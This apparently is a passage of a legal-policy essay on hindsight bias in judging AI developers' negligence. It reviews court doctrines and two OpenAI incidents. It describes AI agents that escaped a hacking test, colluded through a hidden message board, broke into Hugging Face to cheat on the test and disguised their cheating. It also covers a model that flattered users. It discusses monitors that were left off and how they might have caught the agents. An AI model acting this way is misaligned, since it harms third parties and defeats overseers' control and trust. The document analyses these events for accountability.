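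Judges also seem to have worried about hindsight only when it hurt defendants. Companies often attach cautions to an optimistic forecast, and courts may dismiss a suit because a reasonable investor would have noticed them. After a disaster, a routine caution about it looks more prominent than it did before, which helps the company. Gulati and colleagues argue that a serious effort to remove hindsight bias would have to correct this too. An AI developer that published a long list of possible dangers could benefit in the same way if one of them occurred.

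The doctrine also grew broader as judges repeated it. Friendly had noted that a jump in oil prices and New York City's financial crisis came between the bank's two sets of reports. The bank could not have predicted these events any better than the public could, and they revealed little about its lending, so *Denny* wasn't a likely case for hindsight bias. In a related experiment, people who learned that a freak snowstorm had decided a war did not exaggerate how predictable the result had been. In 1990 Judge Frank Easterbrook turned Friendly's remark into a general statement that there is no "fraud by hindsight". Judges then went from using the phrase about twice a year to about 27 times a year, while the number of securities class actions only tripled.

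According to Rachlinski, courts also refuse to let a negligence suit proceed when a bad outcome is the only evidence, except for kinds of accident that ordinarily don't happen without negligence. This could be a serious obstacle in AI cases, because the developer usually holds the test results and internal messages, and the plaintiff can't demand them until the suit gets past the first stage. A judge who dismisses the suit as hindsight would do so when, on Wittlin's account of likelihood ratios, the harm is most valuable as evidence.

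### Split trials and the evidence of obviousness

Rule 42(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order separate trials of separate issues for convenience, to avoid prejudice or to save time and money. The jury can then decide whether the defendant was negligent before it hears how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Hal Arkes and Cindy Schipani recommended this for malpractice cases rather than a higher standard of proof.

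A split trial should make jurors less likely to use the severity of an injury to decide who was at fault, as mock jurors did in the experiments. But jurors would still know that something went wrong. As Gulati and colleagues note, they know that nobody has asked them to assess a defendant's care as an academic exercise. In a suit against an AI developer, the first jury might learn that an agent broke into a hospital's computers but not how many patients suffered. That jury would still need evidence of how much harm the developer should have expected, because the Hand formula depends on it, and lawyers would argue about where that evidence ends and evidence of the actual harm begins.

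Hindsight is a more direct problem in patent law. An inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, but many inventions look obvious once somebody has explained them. Courts therefore also look for evidence that doesn't depend on how the invention seems now, such as whether people wanted a solution for years without finding one, whether others tried and failed, and whether buyers rushed to get it. Success in the market can come from good advertising, but a long record of failed attempts is hard to explain if the answer was obvious.

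The method used in this law would suit a post-incident review, although the law doesn't govern negligence. If critics say that a developer should obviously have used a certain safeguard, a reviewer can check whether other developers already used it, whether the company's own staff had asked for it, and whether researchers had spent years trying to build something like it. If several well-funded teams had tried and failed, the safeguard was not obvious, however simple it looks in the report.

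The Supreme Court has also warned against relying on such aids too rigidly. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), it told courts to beware of hindsight but rejected a strict version of a test that lower courts had used to guard against it. The case concerned a patent on an adjustable gas pedal with an electronic sensor. The justices held that the combination was obvious, so a rule that kept judges from using common sense would have protected an undeserved patent.

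### Custom and regulation

Under Rachlinski's second group of rules, courts compare the defendant's conduct with a standard set before the harm. In ordinary negligence cases, a defendant that followed the custom of its trade can offer this as evidence that it was careful. A reviewer who thinks "anyone could have seen this coming" then has to explain why nobody in the trade acted on it.

Custom can't be the whole test of care. The usual authority for this is another Learned Hand opinion about barges, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver, and hardly any tug owners supplied them at the time. Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices,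 and that courts must in the end decide what precautions are required.

Hand knew that the storm had come, so hindsight could have influenced him. But a receiver was cheap, and an error about the probability hardly matters when a precaution costs so little. If the extra testing in the running example had cost $100,000 instead of $20 million, it would have been worth doing at any probability of a $1 billion disaster above 0.01%. The staff estimated 1%, so a reviewer could have faulted the release without raising their estimate. Courts can overrule an industry's custom most safely in cases like this.

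The cost of a precaution also has to be judged as it looked beforehand. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held two eye doctors negligent for not testing a young woman for glaucoma before she lost much of her sight to it. Eye doctors didn't routinely test people under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 people in that age group had the disease. The court stressed that the test was simple and inexpensive. The test was inexpensive for one patient, but at $10 each, finding one case would have cost about $250,000. An AI developer has the same problem with the many tests it might run.

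Many states defer to medical custom, and Rachlinski writes that doctors who followed it are not liable, but *Helling* shows that custom isn't a complete defense everywhere. Custom would protect an AI developer less than it protects most doctors, because the AI industry is small, its practices change within months, and its companies may all skip a test under the same pressure to launch.

Compliance with a safety regulation is similarly evidence of care that a plaintiff can overcome. Its weight depends on what the regulation requires. If a rule fixes how strong a guardrail must be, compliance is good evidence that the guardrail was reasonable. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act mostly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer can comply with the Act and still have chosen weak safeguards.

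A safety framework is a standard fixed beforehand, so a developer that broke its own rules can hardly dismiss the criticism as hindsight. But holding developers to their frameworks may lead them to promise less. A court can check whether a company ran four specific tests it promised to run before release, while a promise to "test as appropriate" gives the court almost nothing to check. If courts hold developers to their frameworks and excuse them for everything else, the company with the vaguest framework will be the safest from liability. Courts can avoid rewarding vagueness by treating compliance as one piece of evidence and asking separately whether the framework was reasonable when the company adopted it.

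### Directors, defense lawyers and police officers

The business judgment rule gives company directors more protection than custom would. Under the rule, American courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in what they believed to be the company's interest. Shareholders who can't overcome this presumption lose, even if the decision was a bad one. Courts defend the rule partly by saying that they judge business risks poorly after the event.

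Under the rule, courts look at how directors made a decision rather than at the decision itself. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's highest court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a meeting of about two hours, without properly studying what it was worth. The rule also doesn't excuse directors who make no real effort to watch for a central danger. After the 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors because the shareholders alleged that the board had no regular process for monitoring airplane safety. Directors of an AI developer who never arranged to hear about dangerous test results could face a similar claim.

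The business judgment rule protects directors from lawsuits by their own shareholders. It would not protect the company from claims by people its model injured. The difference makes sense because shareholders chose to invest, share in the profits and can spread their money over many companies. None of this is true of a bystander whose records an AI agent deletes.

Courts must also strongly presume that a criminal defense lawyer acted reasonably. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), in which a man sentenced to death in Florida for three murders argued that his lawyer should have looked for more character witnesses and asked for a psychiatric examination. The Court ruled against him, saying that a fair assessment requires that "every effort be made to eliminate the distorting effects of hindsight". To win, a prisoner has to overcome the presumption and show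 a reasonable probability that better work by the lawyer would have changed the result.

An instruction to avoid hindsight probably does little by itself, as the drawbridge trial suggested. The presumption in *Strickland* is more likely to matter, because it changes who wins when the judge is unsure. It also makes winning harder for prisoners who had bad lawyers. The Court accepted this partly because it feared that close review would produce many more challenges and discourage lawyers from taking on clients.

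*Strickland*'s rule on investigation would transfer well to AI developers. The Court gave the most protection to choices a lawyer makes after a thorough investigation, and said that a choice made after a limited investigation is reasonable only so far as there were good reasons for limiting it. On the same principle, a developer that tested a model thoroughly and then misjudged a close case would deserve a good deal of deference, while one that skipped the tests would first have to justify skipping them.

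In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that judges and juries must assess claims of excessive police force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, "rather than with the 20 ...". Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, had hurried into a shop for orange juice, then hurried out when he saw a long line. An officer found this suspicious and had his car stopped, and Graham suffered a broken foot and other injuries. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to apply the standard.

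The Court stressed that officers often have to decide in a split second. That reasoning may fit an engineer who has minutes to decide whether to shut down a misbehaving agent, but it doesn't fit a release that a company planned for months. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the justices unanimously rejected a rule that judged a police shooting solely by the seconds in which the officer was in danger, and required courts to consider what led up to it. A reviewer of an AI incident should likewise ask why the engineer had only a few minutes, since the decision that needs justifying may be an earlier one to operate without alarms.

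### How trust law went wrong

The law of trusts shows what can happen when courts don't notice hindsight bias. A trustee invests money on behalf of someone else, who may sue if an investment fails. English courts at first protected trustees who bought from a short list of approved investments, originally just government bonds. In 1830 the highest court of Massachusetts adopted a more flexible rule in *Harvard College v. Amory*, which let trustees buy whatever a prudent investor would, considering both the probable income and the probable safety of the money.

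Rachlinski describes how hindsight undermined this rule. Courts heard about investments only after they had lost money, and kept finding that they had been speculative. One court held a trustee liable for two investments that made up less than 4% of a large, varied portfolio, because the companies' prospectuses contained "disquieting information". Another blamed a trustee for selling shares at the bottom of the market, as if the trustee should have known that prices were about to recover. A third held a trustee liable for not foreseeing the crash of 1929.

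These rulings gradually became a list of forbidden investments, and trustees responded by buying safe assets with low returns. Yet financial research had shown that an investor can hold some risky assets safely by spreading money among many different assets. Rachlinski estimates that the courts delayed the use of this idea in trust law by about three decades. In the 1990s, reformers drafted new rules under which courts consider the portfolio as a whole.

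The same thing could happen to AI developers if courts and regulators see only the releases that end badly. After each incident they might declare another practice unreasonable, until developers avoid them all, including practices that usually make models safer or more useful. The remedy in trust law was to judge the portfolio as a whole. The equivalent for a developer would be to judge its risk decisions together, including the releases that went well and the models it held back.

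Hindsight may not explain all of these rulings. As Rachlinski concedes, some of the trustees had made strange choices, and the judges may have suspected self-dealing that they couldn't prove. Courts in New York and a few other states said they judged a trustee's conduct and not the investment's performance, but trustees there still lost cases over the wrong kinds of investment, so a court can announce the right principle without following it. Rules about process have a drawback too, because they encourage people to build a paper trail whether or not it improves the decision.

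Rachlinski attributes judges' protection of company directors, but not trustees, from hindsight to people's tendency to see biases more easily in others than in themselves. Judges tend to guard against hindsight in the kinds of cases that juries decide, and to miss it in those they decide themselves, such as trust cases. The business judgment rule fits this explanation poorly, since the Delaware court that hears many of the leading cases sits without a jury. But if he is broadly right, most reviewers of AI incidents may miss their own hindsight bias. Regulators, outside evaluators and developers usually write their own procedures and reach the verdict themselves, so nobody outside the process is there to notice the bias.

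### Europe's defense for undiscoverable defects

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, uses a fixed standard in a different way. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

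An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that the defect could not have been discovered given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time.

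This defense is demanding because its standard is objective. Courts consider the most advanced knowledge that was accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company's own engineers had read. The company also can't defend itself by showing that finding the defect would have cost too much. Under the Hand formula, the developer in the running example could reasonably skip the $20 million round of testing. Under the Directive, its defense would probably fail, because somebody who ran the test would have found the defect.

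This removes the need to estimate the probability of harm, the number that hindsight distorts most. But hindsight can still enter if, after an incident, an expert finds an obscure paper from two years earlier and says that it showed how to discover the defect. The question of whether anyone would have seen the connection before the incident is much like the question of obviousness in patent law, and courts could use the same kind of evidence to answer it.

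The date for judging what was discoverable can also be later than the release if the product stays under the manufacturer's control, as a model that runs on the developer's own computers does. A developer that releases a model in March and learns of a flaw in May can't defend leaving it in place until July by showing that nobody could have found it in March. This is fair, because the developer made a new risk decision each day it kept the model running. The Directive also provides that a product isn't defective merely because a better one, or an update, came out later, which counters a common hindsight argument.

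Many AI incidents will fall outside the Directive. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. A company whose systems an AI agent broke into would have to sue under another law. Member states may remove the defense for undiscoverable defects under certain conditions, so a developer could be liable for a defect in one country but not in another.

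### Dropping the question of reasonableness

If people judge reasonableness so badly in hindsight, courts could stop requiring them to judge it. Porcaro (2026) proposes this for advanced AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities that stay dangerous however careful everyone is, such as blasting with dynamite or handling nuclear waste. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that advanced models belong in this category because developers themselves say the models are increasingly able to break into computer systems and no safeguard is perfect. Under this proposal, the company hosting a model and the person using it might each be liable for the full harm, and judges and juries would not have to interpret the latest research to decide what reasonable care required.

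Strict liability would be particularly good at discouraging the wasteful precautions that hindsight bias encourages. Suppose a release carries a 1% risk of a $1 billion disaster, and a $9 million precaution would cut the risk only to 0.9%. The precaution is not worth taking, because it prevents only $1 million of expected harm. Suppose also that a court biased by hindsight would hold the developer liable for the disaster only if it had skipped the precaution. The developer would then spend $9 million to avoid $10 million of expected liability. Under strict liability, it would pay for the disaster either way. The precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $1 million, so it would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

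Developers might also be more candid under strict liability, because a memo that describes a risk matters much less in court if the developer has to pay regardless of what it knew. The court doesn't declare anyone careless, so a developer that made a sound decision and had bad luck would pay without being blamed for it.

Current law is an obstacle. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of physical harm, while a hacking AI agent mostly causes financial loss and exposes data. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a cyberattack leads to physical harm, or state legislatures could act. Courts also usually exclude activities in common use, which would probably protect everyday use of chatbots but perhaps not the testing of powerful hacking agents, which few companies do.

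Porcaro calls his main example, the OpenAI incident of July 2026, a perfect case for strict liability. But he also says that OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards. If so, more care might have prevented the harm, and negligence law is designed for that situation. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability after a railroad car leaked a toxic chemical in a yard near Chicago, because ordinary care in maintaining the car could have prevented the leak. To meet this objection, Porcaro would need incidents that happened despite good safeguards, or proof that the remaining risk is large even with the best ones.

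Hindsight could also bias a court's decision about which activities are ultrahazardous. Under the usual American test, the court considers whether the activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. A judge who decides this just after a disaster has to estimate a probability in hindsight, as a jury does in a negligence case. A legislature could avoid the problem by listing the activities in advance, but it would have to describe them well enough that the list isn't out of date within a year.

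Strict liability also works only if the developer can pay. A company with $200 million can't lose more than that, so if it faces a possible $1 billion disaster, it will ignore four fifths of the harm when it weighs the risk. Compulsory insurance could help, although insurers have little experience to base prices on. A developer may also be too cautious, because it pays for all the harm a model does but collects only part of the benefit. If researchers use a model to find a new drug, most of the value goes to patients. A company that weighs only its own income against its liability might therefore withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

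Even a well-designed strict liability rule would only settle who pays for the harm. A regulator deciding whether to trust a developer with its next model, or an engineer deciding what to change, would still need to know whether the developer's last decision was a good one. A court would also need to know this if a plaintiff asked for punitive damages, which depend on how badly the defendant behaved. All of these judgments have to be based on what was known at the time of the decision.

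## Two AI incidents reviewed after the fact

A reviewer needs dates to work out what a developer knew when it made a decision. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two of its own incidents and admitted mistakes in both. In April 2025 it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the model flattered people too much. In July 2026 agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face. Some criticisms of these decisions rely on evidence OpenAI already had, and others on things it learned only because the decisions went wrong.

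### The update that flattered people

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

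OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explains how the company decided to launch the new version. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert staff who try out each model by hand said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

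| When | What OpenAI knew or learned | Criticism that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no launch test measured it. | OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy. |
| Before April 24 | The update used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. | OpenAI should have checked whether the model had become too eager to please. |
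| Before April 24 | Standard tests looked good, and users in the trial liked the update. | OpenAI trusted the trial too much. |
| Before April 24 | Some expert testers felt that the behavior was slightly off. | OpenAI should have found out why. |
| April 24 | OpenAI began the launch. | |
| April 25 to 27 | Early use showed that the model was not behaving as intended. | The update was bad. |
| By May 2 | Several changes that had each looked helpful may together have caused the problem. | OpenAI should have predicted how they would combine. |
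| By May 2 | OpenAI fully recognized how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. | OpenAI should have treated sycophancy as a serious safety risk. |

The launch may have been wrong on the evidence OpenAI had, or it may only look wrong because of what followed. OpenAI's explanation relies heavily on the testers, whose assessments, it wrote, "were hinting at something important". Fischhoff's students made a similar judgment when they learned the British had won and decided the officers' caution had mattered. Before the launch, the testers' description "slightly off" could have meant many things. Some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

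A reviewer would have to find out how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well to know how much weight their unease deserved here. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so it may have notes to compare. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious behavior problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 40% of the good ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a problem from 5% to just under 10%. That increase alone is a poor reason to abandon an update that has passed every other check.

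But OpenAI had options besides launching the update or abandoning it, such as spending a few days asking the testers what bothered them. It expected the change to be so subtle that it didn't announce it in advance, so a short delay would probably have done little harm. Under the Hand formula, a 10% chance of a problem affecting hundreds of millions of people easily justifies such a small precaution. A reviewer could have made this criticism even if the update had turned out fine.

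OpenAI also relied on the evidence least able to reveal sycophancy, which was trials of what users like. People often enjoy flattery, so it was foreseeable, without knowing the outcome, that a flattering model could do well in such a trial. Suppose that 5% of updates are flattering, and that users like 90% of those and 70% of good ones. A favorable trial then raises the probability that an update is flattering from 5% to about 6%.

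Testing for flattery would have required someone to think of it beforehand, and people at OpenAI had. They had discussed the risk, researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, and the company's guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy. OpenAI had also just started to reward the model for answers people liked, without measuring whether it had become too eager to please. A defender could reply that the guidelines probably cover many behaviors that OpenAI didn't test before launch, and that this gap stands out only because it is where things went wrong. That reply would be fair if the update had been unrelated to flattery.

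The criticisms in the last two rows of the table are weaker. OpenAI worked out only afterwards that the changes may have combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and even then it called this an early assessment. It also said that using ChatGPT for personal advice had been less common a year earlier. People were already seeking such advice before the launch, so OpenAI might have noticed sooner, but to judge that, a reviewer would need to know what its usage data showed in April.

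Describing the decision as "the wrong call" is therefore defensible, mainly because OpenAI skipped an easy check on a risk it already knew about. The testers' unease supports that verdict less strongly.

The admission is not strong evidence either way. Roese and Vohs would expect people who had been in control to say that nobody could have seen the problem coming. OpenAI didn't say that, perhaps because customers find a mistake that a company can fix more reassuring than one nobody could have prevented. OpenAI also wrote its account after a week of bad publicity, so the testers' original notes would be better evidence of how strong their doubts were.

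OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such doubts even when user trials look good. With the invented figures above, testers would feel uneasy about 42 of every 100 updates, and only 4 of those 42 would have a serious problem. The rule makes sense if blocking a launch means spending a few days investigating the complaint, but if it means abandoning the update, OpenAI would lose many good updates to avoid repeating a problem that lasted about a week.

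### The test that led to the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped their test environment, worked together without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to find ways to cheat on the test. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

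Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's did so in September. City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that a coalition of 15 states had called on the company to be more open. California sued on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it allegedly knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

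A reviewer first has to identify the decision correctly. OpenAI was testing the models inside the company and never intended to release the one that did most of the damage, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had removed some safeguards so that the test would show how well the models could hack, which it needs to know to choose safeguards for the models it does release. The reviewer then has to judge whether it was reasonable to run that test, in that environment, with that much supervision.

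The decision to restart the hacking tests on July 7, after staff had dealt with an earlier security incident, most needs explaining. The dates in the table come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the attack, with some details from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post the company published the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or learned | Criticism that relies on it |
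|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The team's observations should have reached the people in charge of security. |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were misusing an internal service. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. | OpenAI should have stopped the test. |
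| July 5 and 6 | After the service crashed, staff found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They closed the weaknesses they knew about. | OpenAI should have asked why its agents were behaving this way, as well as how they had got in. |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarted the tests. Its monitors for agents' reasoning did not cover them. | OpenAI should have waited or turned the monitors on. |
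| July 19 and 20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to discover its agents' part in the attack, a week after the break-in. | OpenAI was too slow to notice. |
| By August 26 | OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded similar misconduct in training. | OpenAI should have known what it was teaching its models. |
| November | California said OpenAI had admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. | OpenAI ignored a long pattern. |

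Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A reviewer should ask whether these signs looked like warnings at the time, since OpenAI's security staff presumably deal with many alerts that come to nothing. But on June 27 the responders investigated an alert and traced it to agents that were misusing the service, so they had an accurate explanation of part of the problem ten days before the restart.

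By July 6, staff had noticed serious misbehavior or its effects three times in about six weeks. It isn't clear whether anyone knew of all three. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. This may excuse those leaders, but it excuses the company less, because the company had the information and failed to get it to the people who needed it. A critic could have made this point on July 7 from documents that already existed.

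OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on whether it was at fault. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post that they "should have". The second wording means that staff had good enough reason to respond at the time, while the first means only that an earlier response was possible. OpenAI introduced both statements with "with the benefit of hindsight", which fits "could" better, because if the signals were important enough to act on in June, criticizing the failure to act doesn't require hindsight.

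After the July 5 incident, OpenAI staff took the compromised service offline, removed exposed credentials and restricted what agents could do. The agents then escaped through a different flaw that nobody had known about. That is not a good defense, because OpenAI had good reason to expect the agents to look for another flaw, even though it couldn't have known which one they would find. On July 6 it had reported another new flaw, found by its own agents, to the company that makes the same software, and it was about to restart a test of how well agents find and exploit such flaws.

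### Was this attack foreseeable, or only some loss of control?

California's claim that the attack was foreseeable could mean several things, some better supported than others. OpenAI had strong reasons to expect that some agents would break the rules of their test again, because they had been doing so since May. It had weaker but still substantial reasons to expect that they would reach the internet, because a team had already seen this happen. It had much less reason to expect that hundreds of agents would organize themselves and spend days attacking another company.

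The technical report also describes how agents in May used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally made public. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. The May episode counts against the decision to restart only if somebody at the company had noticed it by July 7. If OpenAI discovered it while investigating the attack, it looks like a direct warning largely because of hindsight.

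The outside investigators' findings also suggest that the form of the attack was hard to predict. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra, who works for the nonprofit evaluator METR, wrote that week that her initial view of what had happened was badly wrong. She had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately. She was also surprised by how willing the agents were to help each other and how hard they tried to disguise their cheating.

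Cotra's surprise is good evidence against the claim that anyone could have foreseen this attack. Her job is to study dangerous behavior in AI systems, and hindsight bias should have made her less surprised. But she already knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face when she formed her mistaken view. She was surprised by how they did it and on what scale. She also hadn't seen what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June, so her surprise doesn't show that they should have been surprised.

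Warnings published before July concern the general danger. About ten years earlier, OpenAI had described an AI agent that was supposed to finish a boat race but learned to collect the same targets repeatedly for points. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI says it occurs in all of today's leading models. California adds that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Someone who combined these warnings could have predicted that an agent skilled at hacking might hack in order to cheat. But a warning that applies for ten years gives no reason to expect trouble in one particular week. It supports standing precautions, such as a well-isolated test environment, more than stopping a particular test.

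Whether the restart was justified depends on the general danger of an escape. Waiting, monitoring the agents and isolating them better would each have helped against many kinds of escape, so OpenAI needed to foresee only that some serious escape was likely enough to justify one of these precautions. California could therefore strongly criticize the restart without claiming, as it did, that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable".

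Some other precautions look obvious only now, such as removing the unsolved tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test involved. The test has 898 tasks, and before the attack no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. But nobody had measured how strongly these tasks were linked to the misconduct until the investigation, and a test of growing abilities needs some tasks that no model can solve yet. The test's creators have said that some tasks may be impossible. If OpenAI had read this before July, it had a reason to find and remove the impossible ones, but not every unsolved task.

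OpenAI also found, using a test it created after the attack, that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers' versions use. A critic therefore can't assume that staff knew this figure before the attack. But staff could have guessed that telling agents to stay within bounds would help somewhat, and they might have been able to try it without making the hacking test useless.

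### The monitors that were not running

Before July, OpenAI used a second AI system to read the reasoning of many of its agents and flag misconduct. This monitoring covered a significant majority of the work coding agents did inside the company and many of its largest training runs. It didn't cover the tests that led to the attack.

This criticism relies very little on hindsight. OpenAI was already using the tool on ordinary office programming, but left it off in a test where it had deliberately reduced other safeguards and asked the agents to hack. The main cost was computing power. Suppose the test used $2 million of computing and monitoring cost $400,000, or 20% of that, the share OpenAI's expanded system later used. Suppose also that monitoring had an even chance of preventing an escape that would do $10 million of harm. Monitoring was then worth paying for if the probability of such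 an escape without it was above 8%. These figures are invented, but after the events of May and June it would have been hard to defend an estimate much lower than 8%.

OpenAI goes further and says that the monitoring system it was using in late August would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. By then OpenAI had studied the attack closely and, for its review of past runs, had used what it learned to make its monitor better at spotting the same kinds of behavior. A reviewer judging the decision on July 7 needs to know how well the July version would have worked, and the August result is an optimistic guide to that.

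An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On June 27 staff received one, understood a good deal of what was happening and let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An earlier warning in July would probably have stopped the test if that rule had been in force, but without the rule staff might not have acted on it. The new rule is sensible but, for the reasons behind the law on later repairs, it is weak evidence that the old practice was negligent.

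### More than 80 incidents

California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026).

The complaint's introduction doesn't date the 80 incidents. It mentions them at the end of a paragraph about what OpenAI and others have discovered since the attack. Some may have happened after the attack, and others before it but gone unnoticed. The dates matter because restarting the tests would look much worse if OpenAI had known of dozens of such incidents by July 7.

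OpenAI appears to have found some of them late. It published six in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it disclosed four more, including two that it rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). An incident that nobody noticed can't have warned anyone, but it may still show that OpenAI's monitoring was poor, which the company perhaps should have known. A reviewer therefore needs to know when each of the 80 incidents happened and when somebody at OpenAI first noticed it.

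Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments alone, so the 80 incidents could involve only a tiny fraction of all the agents it has tested. But with this many agents, even a very low escape rate can make an escape likely. If each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, a test with 30,000 agents would have a 95% chance of at least one escape. A developer that runs tests on this scale has to plan for rare events, even if it has never seen one.

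OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by pointing to steps it had taken since the attack, such as notifying affected organizations and setting up a system for disclosing further incidents. These steps came too late to show that the restart was reasonable. The company also said that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

Either side can use that argument. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta have both said their own models hacked real systems during testing. If careful competitors ran similar tests with similar supervision, the practice was at least customary, though *The T.J. Hooper* shows that a whole industry can be careless. But if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the problem. Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures in the weeks after the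 attack, so a reviewer would have to find out what each company knew before the attack.

California and OpenAI also seem to disagree about how the company found out. The California Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own security alert came first, on July 19. The next day, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed the link. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI had contacted it on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. Reviewers could settle most of this from emails and alert logs, without judging how likely the attack had been.

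### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI often cites the outside investigation in its defense. Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent six days at the company's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and praised the company for being forthcoming.

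OpenAI chose which dates Wijk and colleagues could examine, from June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the records they read dated from July 7 or later. Their scope excluded the events of May, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem. As a result, they could describe the agents' actions in detail but could say very little about what the staff knew. OpenAI, now a defendant, is therefore the main public source for judging the decision to restart the tests. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims.

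OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the terms of their work. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report to the company had more than 100. They paraphrased some of the rest. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring about the report's account of the agents' behavior, but it doesn't cover questions the investigators weren't allowed to ask.

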